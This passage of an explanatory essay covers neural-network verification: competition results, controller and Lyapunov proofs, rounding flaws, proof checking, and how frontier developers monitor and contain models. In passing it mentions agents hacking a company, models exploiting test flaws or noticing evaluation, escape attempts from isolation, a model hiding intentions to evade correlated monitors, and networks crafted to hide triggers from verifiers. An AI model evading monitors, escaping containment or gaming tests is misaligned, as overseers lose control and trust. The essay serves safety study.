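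The classifier has 128 hidden neurons, so α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 instances within the limit of 20 seconds each. It proved 40 per cent of them and found counterexamples for the rest. The proofs cover the small classifier but not Sentence-BERT, which might map a new paraphrase to a vector outside the box. A counterexample may also be a point in the box that no real sentence maps to.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

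A proof about an ACAS Xu network covers one decision. It doesn't show that two aircraft stay apart, because each decision changes the positions the next one starts from.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly exercise in which tools verify a neural controller together with the system it steers. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks with 2 to 12 state variables and at most 40 seconds of motion. The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

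One benchmark is a relative of ACAS Xu. Once a second, one of nine small networks advises a pilot to climb, descend or hold, and the pilot picks an acceleration that fits the advice. The aircraft must never be within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of an intruder at the same time. For a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration, CORA and CROWN-Reach (a tool built on α,β-CROWN's library) proved safety at initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder, 22.5 is also unsafe. The specification allows the pilot any mixture of choices, so proofs for these two strategies don't fully establish safety even at 19.5.

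The table gives the time that three of the tools needed for a proof on some of the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
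| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |

Training affects how hard a controller is to verify, as it does for image classifiers. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but CORA verified the robustly trained one about 180 times faster than the ordinary one. CROWN-Reach cut the starting positions into 640 boxes for the ordinary controller and 25 for the robust one.

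The proofs hold only for the starting states in the benchmark. The quadrotor's initial position and velocity may each vary by 0.4 in every direction, but all its angles and rotation rates must start at exactly zero. JuliaReach could prove the property only after shrinking each of the six varying ranges a hundredfold, to a trillionth of the original volume. For CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, CORA succeeded after reducing each range to 40 per cent of its original size, or about 2.6 per cent of the volume.

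CartPole is hard because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run contains 500 decisions, and each adds a little error to the reachable set. The docking problem has simpler dynamics, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, which introduces a square root. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the tools' failure to this nonlinear condition. The controller seems to behave correctly in simulations.

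The verdict can depend on how the controller is modeled. A fourth tool, immrax, treats the network as if it reacted continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under this assumption, immrax found a violation for a single pendulum that the other three tools had verified.

Sasaki and colleagues used the same 12 benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 and found the set of solved and unsolved instances essentially unchanged. JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several of them.

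### Certificates that last beyond a time limit

Reachability proofs cover only a chosen period, whereas a Lyapunov function gives a guarantee with no time limit. It assigns every state a number V, similar to an energy, that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If every step lowers V, the system keeps moving towards the target.

In the earlier feedback example, the controller halves the state x at each step. If V(x) = x², the next value of V is x²/4, so V falls by three quarters at every step from any state except 0. The verifier checks a single step for all states, and the same argument then applies to every later step.

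For a neural controller, the Lyapunov function V is often a neural network too, and the verifier has to bound the difference between V after the step and V before it. The true decrease in V approaches zero near the target, so even a slightly loose bound fails to prove that V decreases there. The competition's Lyapunov benchmark avoids this area by using rings of the form c1 < V(x) < c2. Its system is a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables.

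α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 rings and found counterexamples in the other 12. The networks have only 275 parameters, but that doesn't make the search short, as the clipping experiments on a similar stability benchmark showed.

These proofs also rely on an approximation of the quadrotor. To keep the problem to ReLUs, the designers replaced its equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. A proof about the network applies to the equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

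A related benchmark, cersyve, contains safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier must show that a certificate never labels a forbidden state as safe, and that the system can't leave the states the certificate labels safe. α,β-CROWN decided all 12 instances, proving six of them. PyRAT proved two, and NNV proved none.

### How many verdicts were wrong?

The organisers of the 2025 competition found counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine but not on another, because the two machines round numbers differently. They therefore counted incorrect results once with zero tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth. In the first count, a counterexample can refute another tool's proof only if it still violates the specification when the organisers rerun it. In the second, it may fall short of a violation by up to the tolerance.

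| Tool | Incorrect, zero tolerance | Incorrect, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The counts also include claims of a counterexample that the tool failed to back up with a valid one.

SobolBox samples inputs, uses local search to push the most extreme outputs further, and reports a property as proven if it finds no violation. Its developer calls such a verdict "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still shared first place on two benchmarks, which shows that careful testing often gives the right answer, but it did much worse on safeNLP.

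Each incorrect result cancels 15 correct ones, so a tool gains points by guessing "proven" if more than 15 out of 16 guesses are right. On one benchmark, 59 of 60 properties were true, so a program that always answered "proven" would have scored 440 of the 600 available points.

The count under the zero-tolerance rule is too low. SobolBox got credit for proving 795 of the 1,080 safeNLP properties, but α,β-CROWN got credit for counterexamples to 647 of them, so at most 433 can be true. On CIFAR-100, NNV got credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples out of 200 instances, so the two tools must have contradicted each other at least 19 times. A statistical method added to NNV for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain NNV's verdicts.

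The small-tolerance count can be too high, because a tolerance changes the problem. In the running example, y ≤ 2 is true on the square. If inputs may exceed their limits by a millionth, the input x1 = 1.000001, x2 = 0 is allowed and gives y = 2.000002. One tool could correctly prove the property while another that allows the tolerance "refutes" it.

Ladner and colleagues changed the check for 2026 for this reason. The input must now satisfy the specification exactly. If the output, computed on a fixed reference system, violates the requirement exactly, the counterexample can refute another tool's proof. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points but can't cause a penalty for other tools. Two tools can therefore both earn points for contradictory verdicts, and the organisers acknowledge that the result for a borderline input depends on the software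 that evaluates it.

Benchmarks with known answers avoid the dispute. One of them encodes 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, as networks, much like the encoding in the proof that verification is NP-complete. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly, while SobolBox got 33 wrong.

SoundnessBench, in which every specification is false, exposed false proofs by two of the same tools. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for all 50 instances, but NeuralSAT found 30 and claimed 12 proofs, and CORA found none and claimed 18. The zero-tolerance rule scored all 30 false proofs as correct, while the small tolerance lowered CORA's score from 180 to −2,700. α,β-CROWN's team designed the benchmark, so the tool's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, but the other tools' false proofs are still errors.

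α,β-CROWN's clean record also has gaps in it. A penalty requires some other tool to find a counterexample, and on the hardest problems there may be no other tool that can. Only α,β-CROWN decided any of the Lyapunov instances, so nobody has confirmed its 68 proofs there.

### How rounding can invalidate a proof

The theorems behind these methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers store a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, whole numbers just above 16,777,216 are two apart, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Suppose a neuron adds three numbers:

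16,777,216 + x − 16,777,216.

With x = 1, a computer gets 0 if it works from left to right and 1 if it cancels the two large numbers first. A verifier might therefore prove a property of a network whose output is always 0, while the deployed network computes 1.

In 2020, Jia and Rinard showed that such errors affect real verification results. They found images that a trained network misclassified inside regions that a complete verifier had certified. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network with a hidden trigger that a complete verifier did not detect because of rounding.

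The usual remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The bounds then contain the exact value despite limited numerical precision. PyRAT's team says its tool is sound in this sense.

Outward rounding protects the proof about the exact network, but the deployed network also rounds its values. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that the proof may therefore not hold for the deployed network. It presents networks that detect the order or precision of the machine's arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. All the verifiers in its tests were vulnerable. To prevent this, a verifier would have to cover every order in which the deployed system might add its numbers, which takes much more computation.

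Rounding errors in an ordinary network are usually tiny compared with the margin between two classes, so they are unlikely to invalidate a proof with a comfortable margin. But a supplier who wants a harmful network to pass inspection can choose the weights to make the rounding error large.

### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But when a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, it usually provides no evidence, so the user has to trust thousands of lines of GPU code. A proof-producing verifier also records why each case holds, and a much simpler program checks that record.

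The branch-and-bound proof of y ≤ 2 in the running example needs three cases. For the case z1 ≤ 0, the record would list these facts:

h1 = 0
h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1
z2 = x1 − x2
x1 ≤ 1
−x2 ≤ 1

It would also list a multiplier for each fact: 1, 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. Multiplying and adding gives y ≤ 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2. The checker confirms that the multipliers of the inequalities aren't negative, that the sum is right, and that the three cases together cover the whole square. The second fact, the chord, depends on z2 lying in [−2, 2], so the record must include the same kind of proof for these limits.

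The checker can do all this with exact fractions. Any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, even if the verifier found them with rounded arithmetic. If rounding has made them slightly worse, the exact sum may come out as 2.0000001 and the check fails, but the checker never accepts a false statement.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues described a method of this kind in 2022. The record grows with the number of cases, so hard problems produce large records. Zhou and colleagues' proof for a quadrotor controller went through 1.1 billion cases. If each case needed only 100 multipliers of eight bytes, the file would take 880 gigabytes. The checker could recompute the multipliers instead, but then it would repeat much of the search, and arithmetic with exact fractions is far slower than GPU arithmetic.

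A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier's code. But it applies to the network in exact arithmetic, and it still depends on someone having written the right specification.

The organisers of the 2025 competition said that one long-term goal is for every solver to produce proofs. Under the 2026 rules, a tool's claim to have proved a property still counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

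## How does certification differ from the way AI systems are checked in practice?

Engineers can now run a neural network verifier from ordinary commercial software, at least on small networks. The companies that build the largest AI models rely on tests, monitoring and limits on what a model can access. A proof covers every input in an exactly described set, but nobody yet knows how to give such a description for most of the behaviour that worries these companies.

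### A verifier in commercial software

Many engineers design control systems in MATLAB, which now has an interface to α,β-CROWN. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example for the R2026a release, proves one of the ACAS Xu properties, that the network advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. The engineer loads the limits on the five inputs, picks the network the property applies to, and runs the verifier. The verifier splits the input box and searches for counterexamples with PGD set to 10,000 restarts.

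Much of the example covers preparing the network. MATLAB's copies of the ACAS Xu networks use different units from the competition's, so the engineer has to rescale the first and last layers. The outputs also have the opposite sign. A mistake in either conversion could produce a valid proof about the wrong network.

Standards bodies and regulators are also interested in such proofs. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied formal methods with the aerospace company Collins. An aircraft needs much more than one proved property. The proof about a distant intruder assumes that the sensor readings are accurate, which someone has to show separately.

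### How frontier developers check their models

OpenAI's main safety policy is based on what a model can do. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could create unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI (2026) confirms that this framework remains the basis of its approach. OpenAI says it also draws on ISO 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages AI and doesn't require proofs about a network.

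If evaluations show that a model can't cause some kind of harm, its developer doesn't have to show that it won't. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) judged this argument sufficient for risks such as an irreversible loss of control, because models then lacked the necessary abilities. The argument has since become harder to make. By August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

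A developer in this position can set out its evidence as a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

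The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes technical guidelines under which developers should clean up the training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Developers should also isolate the model from other systems and red-team that isolation (deliberately attack their own safeguards) by using versions of the model from the training run to look for ways to escape. A live monitoring system should alert staff to bad behaviour and be able to pause the run.

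*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) covers the management side of the same guidelines. Someone looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond to it. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run.

OpenAI already monitors its most capable models heavily. Classifiers read a model's internal activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computation as the monitored models.

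In November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

None of these measures formally certifies the network itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar approach, with several layers of safeguards and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before its release. Of the practices described so far, only the MATLAB example proves something about what a network computes.

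| Evidence | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | the tasks in the test | abilities that the test failed to bring out |
| Red-teaming | the attacks that the testers try | attacks they didn't think of |
| Monitoring | what the model actually does | harm before the alert, or harm that the monitor doesn't recognise |
| Certificate | every input in a stated set | other inputs, and harms outside the specification |

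A safety case can include a certificate as evidence for one of its claims. Certificates would be most useful for rare failures, where testing is weakest. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, the safety researcher Joshua Clymer points out that a problem can be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. For example, if 10,000 random test conversations contain no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent. At that rate, there would be about 30,000 failures in 100 million similar conversations.

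### Why a certificate can't yet replace these checks

The most obvious obstacle to certifying large language models is their size. α,β-CROWN often failed on the competition's small vision transformers, and a language model with 70 billion parameters is about 900,000 times as large as the biggest of them. Parameter count can be a poor guide to difficulty, as it was for VGG16, but a language model also has many more attention and normalisation layers, which loosen the bounds.

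Even a verifier that could bound the outputs of any language model exactly would need a condition to check. Robustness requires only that a label stay the same, which a few inequalities between scores can express. But whether an answer is honest depends on what the model has learned about the world, and whether it's harmful may depend on who reads it. A second network could judge the answers, and the verifier could try to prove that this network approves every one of them. However, the proof would hold even if the network approved some harmful answers by mistake.

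The allowed inputs are hard to describe too. A small ball around a prompt contains no other sentence, and an assistant in ordinary use also reads web pages and files its developer has never seen.

AI agents, which use tools and act over many steps, are even harder to certify. A verifier checking a neural controller in a feedback loop has equations for how the physical system responds to each action, but nobody has such equations for the internet. The same command can be a routine test on one server and a break-in on another, so a condition on the model's text alone can't separate the two. This problem arose in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

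Small risks also add up over a long task. If each action had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake, a task of 1,000 actions would have a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one. Ordinary testing also works less well on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running work. The model failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, and added monitoring of the whole sequence of actions.

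### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards guaranteed safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes using three components to prove that an AI system's effects on the world are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For a power grid, the world model might contain equations for how electricity flows after a switch opens, and the specification might limit the probability of an overload in the next hour to one in a million.

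The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has pursued this idea since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026.

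In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million part of the programme that would have developed machine learning for this purpose. Dalrymple, then the director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. The money went to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, now the director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

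These reasons concern the pace of AI and the politics around it, so the change isn't evidence that the 2024 framework can't work. But it did change what the proofs are about, since most of the new effort uses AI to produce proofs about software and leaves the AI itself unverified.

Software is easier to verify formally than a large neural network. A programming language has exact rules, an engineer can often write down what a program should do, and a small trusted checker can confirm a proof regardless of which AI wrote it. There is also a precedent in HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood sustained red-teaming on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The verified components included seL4, the core of an operating system. Writing the proofs took a great deal of human effort, and ARIA hopes AI can take over this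 work.

The programme still funds some work on neural networks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, two of which mention verifying neural networks or machine learning in their titles. One of these is about tensor contraction, the multiplying and summing of large arrays of numbers.

Another project studies supermartingale certificates, which extend Lyapunov functions from predictable systems to systems with random behaviour. Suppose a function V is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. If V starts at 0.01, the system has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever becoming unsafe. To see why, imagine stopping each run at the first unsafe state it reaches. If more than 1 per cent of runs stopped, the average of V would eventually exceed 0.01, which is impossible because it starts at 0.01 and never rises.

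Ammann expects AI to find such functions, often in the form of neural networks, and says checking them takes far less computation than finding them. That's plausible, but checking may still take a lot of computation. If V is a neural network, the verifier has to bound it over a whole region of states, which brings back all the difficulties of convex relaxations.

### When the world model is wrong

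A proof in this framework holds only if the world model is accurate. Engineers have good equations for the flow of electricity in a grid, but nobody has comparable ones for how a population responds to persuasive text or how an untested molecule affects the human body. If a cautious modeller allowed for everything that might conceivably happen, the model would include disasters after almost any action, and the verifier would approve nothing useful.

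Ammann proposes making the assumptions easier for people to inspect. Once AI finds the proofs and a trusted program checks them, people mostly have to trust the specification and the assumptions around it. The programme funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and edge cases. It also plans monitors that compare the real system's behaviour with the world model and report any mismatch. I think this is a good approach for a power grid, where operators can usually correct a small deviation, but a weaker one for irreversible actions, where the first sign that the model was wrong may be the harm itself.

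Writing the specification also means deciding how much risk is acceptable, and for whom. Ammann treats this as an open problem for social science as much as for mathematics. She also notes that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system they are dealing with. The MATLAB conversions raise the same concern on a small scale.

### Do proofs of the parts add up?

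One could certify the smaller components around a large model instead of the model itself. Ammann describes a system with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, in which the proof covers their combined behaviour. The main controller can then be arbitrarily large and unpredictable.

For example, let the state x change to x + u after each action u, and call the system safe while x lies between −1 and 1. The backup controller uses u = −x/2, which halves the state. The monitor allows the main controller's action only if x + u lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise switches to the backup. If the system starts safe, it's safe after one step, whichever controller acts. The same argument applies to every later step, so we can prove the system always stays safe without knowing how the main controller works.

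The proof holds whatever the main controller does, but it depends on the equation for x. If wind can push the state by a further 0.1 in either direction, the monitor might allow an action that takes x to 1, and the wind could then carry it to 1.1. The monitor therefore has to use a limit of 0.9 instead.

Proofs about separate components don't automatically combine. Consider two controllers with states a and b:

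next a = a/2 + b
next b = b/2 + a

Each controller halves its own state at every step when the other state is held at zero, so one could prove that each is stable on its own. If the two are connected and start from a = b = 1, both states grow by 50% at every step and reach about 58 after ten steps. Each proof is correct, but it assumes that the other state stays at zero, which is false once the controllers are connected.

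Assume-guarantee reasoning deals with this by stating the assumption in each proof. The proof for a might show that a stays within one limit if b stays within another, and the engineer then checks that each proof's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption. If each state passed on only 0.4 of its value to the other, the larger of the two would shrink by at least 10 per cent at every step, and the combined system would be stable. Capucci and Myers have written about combining Lyapunov functions in this way.

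How much of this applies to a frontier model depends on the component. A program that blocks every network connection outside an approved list has an exact specification, and a proof about it would hold whatever the model did. Such a proof would strengthen the sandboxes that OpenAI relies on, although an agent could still do harm through an approved connection. ARIA's new cybersecurity projects include work on containing AI agents.

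Classifiers that monitor a model's activations are harder to certify in a useful way. A classifier can be much smaller than the model it monitors, so a verifier might be able to prove that the classifier flags every point in some region of activations. But nobody can say exactly which activations accompany an attempt to steal data, and attempts that produce activations outside that region could still go undetected.

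Combining imperfect safeguards has a similar problem. If two monitors each miss 1 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same attack only 1 time in 10,000. Without independence, the two error rates guarantee only that this happens at most 1 time in 100. A model that hides its intentions could evade both monitors for the same reason, so it is safer to plan for 1 in 100.

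### Can a certificate mislead its users?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness may provide "more security theater than actual security". They don't dispute the proofs, but they object that a certificate guarantees a stable prediction around whatever input the system receives, even if an attacker has already changed that input.

In the running example, the label is again "high" when y is above 1 and "low" otherwise. At (0.4, 0), y is 0.8, so the label is "low", and the Lipschitz certificate has a radius of 0.1. If an attacker moves the input to (0.8, 0), y becomes 1.6, the label changes to "high", and the certified radius is 0.3. The deployed system receives only the altered input, and the radius it certifies is three times as large as the original input's.

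That certificate is still informative. If the attacker could only move inputs by less than 0.3, the original input would lie inside the certified ball and have the same label, so the attack would have failed. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against attackers with a known limit. In practice, a defender rarely knows the limit, and an attacker has no reason to stay within it.

Attackers can also make changes that a certificate doesn't cover. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 8/255 doesn't protect against an attacker who turns a single black pixel white, or against one who planted a hidden trigger during training, if the trigger changes the image by more than the radius.

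Cullen and colleagues suggest that certificates may help attackers. A certified ball contains no successful attack, so an attacker who knows its radius can skip it and search further out. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This restriction could help when the model runs behind an online service, but for many methods anyone who has the weights can compute the certificates.

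Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but fear that users who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other defences. They also reject the argument that today's certificates are only for experts, since managers without technical training may make decisions based on them. Their paper doesn't measure how often people make this mistake, and they call for research on it.

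They also want researchers to report what users need to know to choose a method, including its memory use, its running time and how easily it runs in parallel. The verification competition is a useful start but leaves out randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks. They point to OpenDP as an example for software. It is an open library of privacy tools whose developers check both the code and the proofs behind it. Work on deploying privacy tools exposed rounding errors that researchers had overlooked, and verifiers are also vulnerable to such errors.
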